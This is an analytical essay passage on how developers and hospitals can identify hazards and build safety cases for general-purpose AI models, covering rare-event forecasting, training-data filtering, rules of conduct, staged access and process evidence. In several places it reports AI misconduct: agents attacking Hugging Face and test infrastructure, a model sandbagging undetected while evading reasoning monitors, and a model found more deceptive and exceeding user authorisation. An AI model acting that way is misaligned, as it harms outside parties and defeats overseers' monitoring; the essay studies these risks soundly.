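For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some misses were very large. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that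 extrapolated from all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones. Accuracy improved with larger samples, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

These results are encouraging for a difficult problem, but most concern the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance that the model gives any useful instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. No forecast covered a deployment more than about 1,000 times larger than the test, and a popular model receives billions of queries.

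Later researchers have tried to measure rare behaviour directly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, move towards it in stages. Suppose testers want to know how often a model produces an extremely long answer. They send 100 prompts and keep the tenth that produce the longest answers. They generate 100 similar prompts that do at least as well, keep the top tenth again, and repeat the step once more. If 20 of the last 100 answers are long enough to count, the estimated probability is

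0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers induced extremely long or repetitive answers and estimated how likely such answers were. But the estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts, which they built from random numbers using another model's vocabulary. The researchers present the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models and don't claim to show how often users would get such answers.

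OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from conversations that resemble real use, but Eshra and colleagues report that it becomes imprecise when behaviour is rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. According to the paper, a convenient assumption about a model's internal activations tends to produce overestimates for rare events. All these methods need testers to name the behaviour first, so they can show that a known hazard is more common than it looked but can't identify a new one.

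### When use stops resembling the tests

All these estimates extrapolate from testing to later use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability is always specific to one environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. The problem is harder for general-purpose models because people keep using them in new environments.

Testers can correct for differences between their questions and users' questions if they know how large those differences are. Li and colleagues weight each test by how common that kind of task is in real use, divided by how common it was in testing. If questions about drug interactions make up 5% of patients' conversations but 1% of the tests, each of those tests counts five times. The correction fails for subjects the testers never tried, because they have no results to weight. Developers can take the proportions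 from an earlier model's logs, but Jones and colleagues warn that people may use a more capable model in new settings.

Attackers make the proportions unstable because they choose questions that get the answers they want. A phrase that defeats a model's safeguards might occur by chance once in 10 million conversations, and then thousands of people might copy it from a website. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who didn't adapt to the model's answers. Böhme's estimate in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) is similarly limited to the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, using a similar or less efficient fuzzer, will find a flaw that the tester missed.

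The testers may adapt too. Böhme's fuzzer chose later inputs based on what it had learned from earlier ones, which speeds up the search but breaks the assumption that each input is an independent draw from the same source. Ten minutes into the image software experiment, he used the same kind of statistics to predict how much of the code the fuzzer would have run after 15 minutes. He predicted 71.7%, but the real figure was 83.3% because the fuzzer had suddenly reached new code. Exploratory testers adapt in the same way, so the 11 failures that Shapira and colleagues describe can't simply go into the Good–Turing formula.

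Giving a model new tools can make an old sample nearly useless. A million conversations without a problem, all with a chatbot that only writes text, can't be used to estimate what it will do with an email account. A better scaffold or a larger token budget can have the same effect. After such a change, the developer has to recognize that a new count is needed and start one.

Finally, poor detection can make the estimated chance of finding a new type of problem too low. If reviewers overlook types that appear only once, f₁ falls and the estimate falls with it, reaching zero if they recognise no problems at all. Böhme notes that the statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of flaw that the testing software can recognise.

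Li and colleagues partly solve this problem by having a cheap judge model label most of the sessions and a more reliable reviewer check some of them. The method requires that every real failure have some chance of being checked. In one experiment it reduced the number of reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896, though the developer had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. A detector can also easily narrow which failures are counted. In their main experiment, the detector counted a session as free of failures if an earlier judge had scored it as broadly successful, so it could have missed an agent that finished its task but leaked a password on the way.

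### Frequency and severity

Even an accurate estimate of how often unseen problems occur leaves out how much harm they do. If hazard i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of conversations and causes harm sᵢ each time, the expected harm per conversation from unseen hazards is

the sum of pᵢ × sᵢ over all the unseen hazards.

Good–Turing estimates only the sum of the pᵢ. Two chatbots could each have about a 0.12% chance of showing an unseen problem in a conversation. One might have a dozen unseen faults that garble the layout of an answer, while the other has the same faults and also, about once in 10 million conversations, persuades a patient to stop taking a medicine that keeps her alive. That hazard adds only 0.00001 percentage points to the total, which is too little for the estimate to detect.

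The number of unseen hazards doesn't indicate how harmful they are either. Chao's formula might suggest 18 unseen types for both chatbots, and those types could all be trivial or include one that kills. Reviewers also can't assume that the types they missed are about as harmful as those they found. Severe harms may need an unusual combination of user, tools and circumstances, which would make them less likely to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations.

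Sampling can provide far less evidence than a safety case needs. Buhl and colleagues' sketch requires the yearly chance of a catastrophic event to be below one in ten million. If a model has 10 million conversations a year and any one of them could start such an event, the rate has to be below about 1 in 100 trillion conversations. By the rule of three, showing that directly would take 300 trillion trials without such an event, all representative of real use and judged by someone who would recognise the beginning of a catastrophe.

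## Narrowing what the model can do or be used for

A developer that can't run 300 trillion trials can try to rely on them less by limiting what a general-purpose model can do or how people use it. Such limits can bring the model closer to a system with a stated intent. That would help restore the four premises behind a completeness claim: the intent is written down, it covers everything people want, the set of deviations is exhaustive, and the system does nothing beyond the intent. Developers can define the conditions of use, filter the training data, write rules of conduct or restrict access, and each measure supports different premises.

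### Defined conditions of use

Makers of self-driving cars state an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the car to work properly. If the domain is motorways in clear weather, evidence that the car is safe there does not show that it is safe on city streets or in snow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf, who had earlier led the hazard analysis of Codex, proposed defining such a domain for AI systems in general, including general-purpose models. She argued that a general model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risks without one. She compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements and have no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle.

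Assessors describe the domain under five headings:

- the application, such as health, finance or law;
- the people involved, from users to those whose data trained the model;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability;
- assets, such as data, computing equipment and money.

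They then work through every heading, including those that seem to carry no risk, and ask what hazards could arise from combinations. One of Khlaaf's sample entries concerns software that classifies skin cancers. The application is health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The resulting hazard is that the data include too few patients with non-white skin, so the software could mistake their cancers for harmless marks. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B on the scale the Codex team used. She criticises that earlier analysis for using headings, such as "application" and "system design", that are too general to derive hazards from systematically.

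Defining a domain mainly helps with the premises that people have written down the intent and left nothing out. A hospital that restricts its chatbot to questions about patients' current prescriptions can list the chatbot's functions, such as stating the dose and explaining side effects, and a team can look for deviations from each. The team also knows which questions to sample for testing. But the underlying model keeps all its other abilities, and a sentence in the hospital's documents won't stop it from writing attack code if a patient asks. The hospital has to enforce the domain by giving the chatbot only the tools it needs, and perhaps by adding separate software that blocks answers on other subjects.

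One objection to narrowing a model's uses is that people buy a general model because it can draft a contract, debug a program and plan a holiday. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and she lists 17 areas of application. The health area alone would cover the prescription chatbot, the skin classifier and much else. A developer selling to everyone could never finish these assessments, and would have to forbid any use that nobody had assessed. Khlaaf replies that it would be unproductive, and contrary to established safety practice, to assume that developers must first solve the problem of evaluating a model for every conceivable task. This is a good answer for the hospital, which can assess its own use, but it is less helpful for a public chatbot, which people value because it will attempt any question.

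There is little direct evidence that defined domains reduce the number of missed hazards in general models. Khlaaf's position paper gives a few illustrative entries and relies on the concept's success with self-driving cars. Even with cars the record is mixed, since robotaxis with restricted operating areas still got in the way of San Francisco's emergency crews. Conditions of use can also change quickly. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about always-on agents built on Astra to the model's system card (its published safety report). Updating the assessment is the right response to a new use, but it depends on someone noticing the change.

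### Filtering the training data

Developers can change the model itself by filtering out text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so that the model never learns that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology.

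They compiled a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter stage afterwards. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the later stage and kept the ones it judged harmless, which cut the share removed there to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

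The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model that always chose the longest answer would score 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers also used a version in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. On this version the filtered models scored no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

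They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training, covering about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had lasted less than a tenth as long. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled one such safeguard, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

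This could strengthen an inability argument. If a developer can show that the model never saw the material, its reason for expecting a low score doesn't depend on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities. Showing this also provides evidence from development, which assurance researchers such as Feakins and colleagues want in a safety case.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Filtering whole documents either leaves such fragments in or discards a lot of harmless text with them. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.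 With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little ability in other subjects, apart from some in biology.

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging, although frontier models are far larger than the ones tested. Filtering can also introduce a hazard. Some of Rathi and Radford's models answered medical questions in fluent sentences that were completely wrong, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer that filters out a subject therefore also has to make the model decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford found this easier than expected, since their models trained with tokens removed learned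 to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model.

Filtering removes knowledge only from the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. None of the defences they tried withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning. A model with a search tool might therefore recover much of what the filter removed. But a person with the same search tool could find the passages without the model, so the model may add little.

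Other researchers doubt that the protection lasts. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow recovery, and their new tests of O'Brien and colleagues' models lead them to dispute the advantage reported for filtering. Evidence from other kinds of models is also discouraging:

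- *Protein models:* *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that people could reverse the filtering at relatively low cost.
- *Genetic models:* *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) presents evidence that one model had probably acquired knowledge about the virulence of viruses despite filtering.
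- *Image generators:* In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models produced some unsafe images even after training on data labelled 0% unsafe, a label that is only as good as the software that applied it. Later fine-tuning on exclusively safe images made them less safe.

These models learn from different data than language models do, so the results don't transfer directly. But the results suggest that a developer should test a filtered model as thoroughly as any other.

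Filtering also suits some hazards better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as producing abusive text. It may also work poorly for hacking, because much of what teaches a model to find flaws in code also teaches it to write good code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. Feakins and colleagues think developers can't remove this kind of knowledge completely because the datasets are so large.

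Filtering helps with only one of the four premises, that the system does nothing beyond what its designers intended, and only for subjects that someone has already named as dangerous. It can't remove an ability that nobody has thought of, except by accident.

### Written rules of conduct

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are public documents in which the companies describe how they want their models to behave, including when to refuse and whose instructions to follow when instructions conflict. They are the closest thing a general-purpose model has to a design intent, but they don't list capabilities, so a rule against helping people build weapons doesn't show whether the model could.

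A rule of conduct does give a team something to analyse. Suppose the rule is that an agent works only on the computer systems its user has authorised. The team could apply HAZOP guidewords to it like this:

| Guideword | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The agent ignores the limit and breaks into an outside system |
| Less | The agent refuses to work on a system that the user did authorise |
| As well as | The agent does the authorised work and also probes a neighbouring system |
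| Part of | The agent stays out of the outside system but asks another agent to enter it |
| Other than | The agent changes the record of what the user authorised |

Each deviation suggests a test. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test for the deviation in the first row. It used the hardest tasks from the original evaluation in a simulated environment to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did. A team that had worked through the guidewords in the spring might have proposed this test before the Hugging Face attack, although that is easier to see in hindsight.

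OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around the model's refusals and obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

These are large improvements, but they are OpenAI's own figures for its own product, and each covers only a few rules in the Model Spec. If there had been 100 tests of whether Astra would attack the infrastructure, a result of zero attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Refusing 91.5% of hostile requests lets about one in 12 through. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 83% of the time. In addition to refusals, OpenAI screens requests with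 classifiers and monitors accounts.

Measuring conduct may also become harder. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read this reasoning, it could deliberately underperform undetected. OpenAI found this mostly in adversarial tests, and Astra broke fewer safety rules overall. But having few flags is weaker evidence of good conduct if the model is better at avoiding them.

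A model can also follow every rule and still cause harm. Khlaaf objects to treating alignment with human values as if it were safety. In her view, a statement of values is a kind of system requirement, and safety engineers have to ask what harm a system could do while meeting its requirements. For example, a hospital chatbot might answer each question accurately, as instructed. Patients might then stop phoning the pharmacist, who used to ask what other drugs they were taking, and dangerous interactions could go unnoticed.

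Written rules therefore help document the intent and let people look systematically for deviations from the rules. They do much less to ensure that the intent is complete, and they can't show that the model has no other functions.

### Restricted and staged access

A developer can also limit who may use a model or one of its features, and widen access in stages. OpenAI did both with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. In one test that asked Astra to exploit recently disclosed flaws, the model also found and used two previously unknown ones.

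Two days later OpenAI released the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow in the next few days. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue, a tier for defenders without the system-level filters that can block legitimate security work. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the standard version could do defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not create attacks.

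Restricting a feature protects only against hazards the developer knows about, while limiting the number of users also reduces the harm from unknown ones. OpenAI could withhold Astra's advanced hacking features because it had measured them, but an undiscovered capability would have reached every user of the standard version. OpenAI planned to limit the number of Astra users for only a few days, so its release plan mainly protected against a hazard it already knew about.

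Staged access can also help find hazards, if the developer examines what happens at each stage. Finding no problems in a small first stage rules out only fairly common ones, so a cautious developer would go through several stages, each a few times larger than the last, and review the records from each before moving to the next.

However, developers choose trusted defenders for the early stages because these users are unlikely to misuse the model, so their records contain little evidence about what criminals would do with it. Developers are also under pressure to widen access. TestingCatalog reports that an earlier OpenAI program for cybersecurity work grew from a limited pilot to include thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. This growth allows more defenders to find and fix flaws, but it also gives OpenAI more people to vet and monitor.

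Restricting users does little about harm that the model causes by itself. For Astra, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools and can stop a task. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Access limits also come too late for harm that occurs during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. For later models, OpenAI has added stricter isolation and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Once people can download a model's weights, the developer can no longer restrict access.

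Staged access partly compensates for incomplete hazard identification, because it limits the harm a missed hazard can do while people are still looking for it. It doesn't make any of the four premises true.

### What each leaves undiscovered

Suppose the hospital uses all four means. It limits its chatbot to questions about current prescriptions and buys a model whose developer filtered out hazardous biology. It also writes a rule that the chatbot must refer doubtful cases to a pharmacist, and opens the service on one adult ward first. Some hazards would still go unnoticed:

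- The conditions of use don't help with hazards inside them. A question about taking St John's wort with a blood thinner is a permitted question, and the chatbot may still answer it wrongly.
- The filter leaves in place every ability that nobody asked the developer to remove, such as a talent for persuading people.
- The rule about doubtful cases covers only those that the chatbot treats as doubtful. If it is confidently wrong, it refers nobody, and staff have no reason to look.
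- The pilot can't reveal problems that affect only children, since the ward has none, and it is too small to reveal rare ones.

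## What evidence about the process can certify

The hospital has narrowed its chatbot as far as it can, and a manager now has to sign a document that lets patients use it. To justify signing, she needs an argument that no important hazard remains. She has some test results, but most of her evidence is about who searched for hazards, which methods they used and how long they took.

### The argument for a designed and a trained system

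The argument has the same outline whether engineers designed the system or a developer trained it. It needs the four premises about design intent and one more, that the system in use is the one people examined. Engineers can often take this last premise for granted because plants and aircraft change slowly and through formal procedures, but models change every few weeks.

| Premise | Evidence for a designed system | Evidence for a trained model | What remains unsupported for the model |
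|---|---|---|---|
| People have written down the intent | Drawings, requirements, operating limits | Conditions of use, rules of conduct | Most of what the model can do falls outside both |
| The intent leaves nothing out | Review by users, specialists and regulators; standards that reflect past accidents | Threat models, lists of risks, incident reports | Harms that nobody has imagined |
| The team has considered every deviation | Guidewords or failure conditions for every part or function | Guidewords for named functions; capability tests with elicitation | Functions nobody has named; skill the testers failed to bring out |
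| The system does nothing beyond the intent | Tracing and structural coverage | Open-ended testing, log review, filtered training data | Behaviour that didn't occur in the search or that nobody recognised |
| The system in use is the one examined | Control of changes to parts and code | Version records, limits on access and tools | Changes by users, and any change after people download the weights |

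The evidence for a designed system has gaps too. The team at the fertiliser plant worked from a specification that lacked a requirement for a seal-gas valve, and nobody noticed. But a specification gives reviewers something to check the search against. A reviewer who doubts a HAZOP can pick a pipe from the drawing and look for it in the minutes. The refinery study that MacGregor described divided its unit into 22 parts, so anyone could check whether the team had examined all of them. There is no such drawing of a model's behaviour, so a reviewer who checks the chatbot's test records for a missing topic, such as herbal remedies, has to think of the topic herself.

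### The strongest claim for each

For a designed system, the most that people can claim is:

> The team looked for hazards from deviation across the whole stated function.

For a trained model, it is:

> These methods, with this effort, on this version with these tools, had found these hazards by this date.

The engineers can claim to have examined the whole design because they have a list of its parts and a set of guidewords to apply to each. The claim doesn't cover functions missing from the specification, or harm the system causes while working as specified. The engineers may also have missed causes, as Suokas and Pyy found when they judged four methods against past accidents.

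The hospital manager has to fill in every part of her claim. She might write that two pharmacists and a security tester spent 300 hours on version 4.2 of the chatbot between 1 and 28 May. Its only tool during the tests let it read a patient's current prescriptions. The testers tried 3,000 sampled questions, ran 500 automated conversations, read all the logs and found 12 hazards, which she lists. An outsider can check each of these statements, but they could all be true even if the testers missed a hazard that later killed a patient.

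### What voids the claim about a model

A report of what testers found in May stays true, but it no longer supports a decision once the chatbot in use differs from the one they tested or people use it differently.

If the supplier trains the model a little more to make its answers friendlier, nobody can work out from a description of the change which test results still hold, because training adjusts weights that contribute to many behaviours at once. When a chemical plant replaces a valve, the HAZOP team can reopen its study of just that part and the parts connected to it, but testers can't limit their retesting to one part of a model in the same way.

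Evidence of a hazard carries over to a new version of a model better than evidence of safety does. If the old version gave a dangerous answer about St John's wort, testers have good reason to ask the question again, and the hazard should stay on the list until they show that it is gone. Safe answers to 3,000 questions from the old version are weak evidence that the new one is safe.

A better scaffold can invalidate the claim even if the weights stay the same. The supplier might let the chatbot remember earlier conversations and send messages to the pharmacy. A skill that was too unreliable to matter in May could become reliable with memory, and a wrong answer that a nurse used to catch could go straight into an order. GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores show how much a scaffold can affect performance, and an outsider can publish a better one at any time without telling the developer.

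Adding a new class of user doesn't change the model or its tools, so the results about what the model can do still hold. But suppose the hospital opens the chatbot to anyone who visits its website. The 3,000 questions came from inpatients, so they no longer resemble what people ask. The threat models are also out of date, since they don't include a parent asking about a child's dose or someone lying to get opioids.

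Developers can prepare for some of these changes by building in a margin, though this helps only with capabilities that somebody has measured. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolds, and for additional training that uses up to 10% as much computing power as pretraining. Once these allowances are used up, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. Suppose a model scores 10% on a hacking test with a threshold of 25%, and the testers think better elicitation could add 8 points. That leaves 7 points for the coming year's improvements. A new scaffold that adds 10 points would exceed that margin, even if it appeared after a month.

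According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety report on a model if later training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It also reassesses at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Blockport doesn't list a new class of user among the triggers for revision.

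Another possible trigger is a general measure of how capable a model has become. On 30 November 2026, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it comes directly from the average loss per token:

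perplexity = e^(average loss).

An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, the same as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A drop in perplexity could be a sensible reason to search for hazards again, but like any average, it wouldn't show which new abilities to look for.

### Process evidence in a safety argument

Engineers have long disagreed about how much process evidence should count. Aviation relies on it heavily, because tests alone can't show that critical software is reliable enough. Critics object that good procedures don't guarantee a good product, and that little evidence shows how much safety each extra procedure adds. Testing the finished product gives direct evidence of its safety, but only if the test is trustworthy.

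Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, argued in the mid-2000s for combining the two kinds of evidence. In their view, the main argument should rest on evidence about the product, and an argument about the process should explain why that evidence can be trusted. When the pressure vessel holds at a load above its working limit, for example, the test result is evidence that the vessel is strong enough. The gauge's calibration record gives a reason to trust the reading, but without the test result it would be no evidence about the vessel.

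*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar separation into the structure of a safety case. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other values such as fairness and privacy), integrated (connecting the technical claims with the social setting) and grounded (tying both to established safety practice). The main argument about a system covers a list of hazardous scenarios and how people have dealt with each. Where it relies on that list, it links to a separate confidence argument about how people generated, reviewed and updated the scenarios.

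In this structure, process evidence supports confidence in the list of hazards, and the rest of the case supports the claim that those hazards are under control. One example is a satellite that detects wildfires and alerts a ground station. Its two hazards are that the emergency services could miss a fire or respond to one that doesn't exist. The requirements include locating a fire to within 200 metres, reporting it within three hours, and detecting 95% of the fires that the instrument captures. False alarms must be no more frequent than in the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A reviewer can judge this list quickly because the satellite's function can be described in one sentence and can go wrong in only a few ways.

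Another of their examples shows why a hazard list must draw on more than the stated function. In intensive care, standard procedure requires a nurse to have a written prescription before giving a drug by infusion. A study of practice found that in emergencies nurses sometimes give the drug first, on the understanding that the doctor will write the prescription later. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. Analysts who had read only the procedure would probably have missed this hazard.

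Habli and colleagues criticise work on frontier AI for concentrating on a model's capabilities in isolation from any setting. They argue that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own, and they want evidence from capability tests, audits and red teams to feed into a wider argument about the system and the people around it. This suits the hospital, which controls the setting. A developer doesn't know most of the settings in which customers will use its model, but it does know its own test environment, where the July incidents began.

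Buhl and colleagues give a different reason for using safety cases with frontier AI, which is flexibility. Test methods that a regulator fixes in advance may be out of date within a year. With a safety case, the developer chooses methods that suit the system and has to explain why they are sufficient. It also has to justify its own framework, not just report that it followed it.

This is a good argument for letting methods change, but a developer that chooses its own tests can choose ones that its model is likely to pass. Reviewers need enough time and expertise to notice this, and they have little time. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* points out that when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. OpenAI cancelled the release after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor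 and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The tests didn't have to be complete to justify that decision, because finding a hazard is enough reason to stop.

### Putting doubts on the record

A safety case can also include the reasons it might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. Defeaters play a large part in Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety arguments that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. Its users write the case for a claim, look for defeaters, and then assess the remaining risk and doubt. They can answer a defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim to remove it, or record it as an accepted doubt.

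The hospital manager might record these four:

| Doubt | What the hospital does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed the model during the tests | Checks the version records, which show no change | Answered |
| The judge model can't recognise drug interactions | Has a pharmacist reread 500 transcripts; she finds two dangerous answers | New hazard on the list, and a new search of the other transcripts |
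| All the sampled questions came from adults | Restricts the chatbot to adult wards | Claim narrowed |
| The chatbot has a harmful ability that nobody has thought of | Limits its tools, reviews the logs weekly, and names the person who accepts the risk | Open |

Any general-purpose model might have an unknown ability, and nobody can rule this out, so readers may learn to skip warnings about it. Managers and reviewers can make these warnings more useful by tying them to facts about the search, for example that nobody with training in toxicology took part.

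A developer's own framework can be a source of defeaters. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a capability, one of which is that the risk be measurable. Capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria, such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), go into research categories. That is a reasonable way to organise research, but if a model can sandbag, its low scores on the tracked capabilities can't be trusted. A safety case that relies on a low score for biological weapons should therefore list sandbagging as a doubt about that score, whatever category the framework puts it in.

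Turning a list of open doubts into a degree of confidence is harder. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and others applied Assurance 2.0 to the argument that a model can't give criminals significant help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, though the attempt helped them improve the argument.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) take up a further doubt, that nobody involved understands the safety case. They observe that a good case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system, but that this no longer follows if people are in a hurry and an AI model produces documents that merely seem coherent. They propose that the person who makes the decision write a statement of what she understands,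 and show that she can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She would also keep a register of what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. The hospital manager, for example, might have to predict what the chatbot will tell patients when the prescription records are unavailable, and she isn't ready to sign if she can't.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Their analysis raises three timing challenges to a claim about taking the agent out of service. Staff may respond too slowly after they detect a problem, the agent may become more capable during the period the claim covers, and its code may already be in shipped products. Working through such questions changed the system and the decision as well as the documents. This is encouraging,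 but the team that developed the method also ran the trial, and it hasn't yet used the proposed tests on a real decision-maker. The team also found that frontier developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the model itself. A hospital that buys a model therefore has to record much of the model's development as unknown.

### Evidence from the whole development

That gap matters to Feakins and colleagues, who want evidence from every stage of a system's life until its retirement, not only from tests just before release. Before training, managers would consider the risks of the planned design, for example whether it would produce reasoning that people can't read. During training, the developer might change the data or methods in response to a particular danger. Staff would keep a hazard log listing each hazard and who is dealing with it, and a named risk owner would decide whether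 to accept the remaining risk.

They warn that without this work a safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that approves a decision people have already made. This has happened in mature industries. According to Habli and colleagues, the review of the 2006 loss of a British air force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted the risk of safety cases turning into paperwork.

Evidence from development supports fewer claims about a trained model than about an aircraft. An aircraft's development records explain why each function is there. A model's records can help explain why it lacks some ability, if the developer filtered the relevant data, or why it behaves badly in some way, if the developer accidentally rewarded cheating. They don't explain most of what the model can do. Feakins and colleagues are still right that developers need such evidence. All three July incidents happened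 during testing, so a safety case that covered only release would not have covered them.

OpenAI moved in this direction after the incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines published on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. Under the guidelines, developers should review training tasks so that models don't earn rewards by cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which training stops. They should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, can alter, and use monitors that can pause a run and alert a member of staff. The guidelines don't cover the release of models or their use inside the company.

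OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for such work. It says the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability makes it hard to build them as rigorously as those for aviation or nuclear power. That problem is real, but it explains only part of what went wrong in July. Checking whether a test network had an open internet connection, or reading the logs from April, required no theory of emergent abilities. Ordinary process evidence could have exposed those failures.

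The guidelines also include a step for collecting defeaters. thezvi lists "Dissents (pre-mortems)" among the headings, along with approval by senior leaders and "Residual risk completeness". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and write down why, which can make it easier for junior staff to raise doubts before the training run begins. thezvi thinks that even full use of the guidelines wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries in particular about relying on lists, which pre-mortems also produce, though theirs are less predictable.

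By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also reported that the company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from the test environment. A review at each stage comes closer to what Feakins and colleagues ask for. How much these reviews add depends on whether later reviewers see the doubts raised earlier.

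### All the pathways, or all the known pathways

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, think that the companies' safety frameworks claim far too much. They reviewed five frameworks from 2023 to March 2025 and argue that the companies' evidence supports only the claim to have dealt with all the known pathways to catastrophe, not all the important ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about advanced AI, published the essay, though the essay presents the views as the three writers' own.

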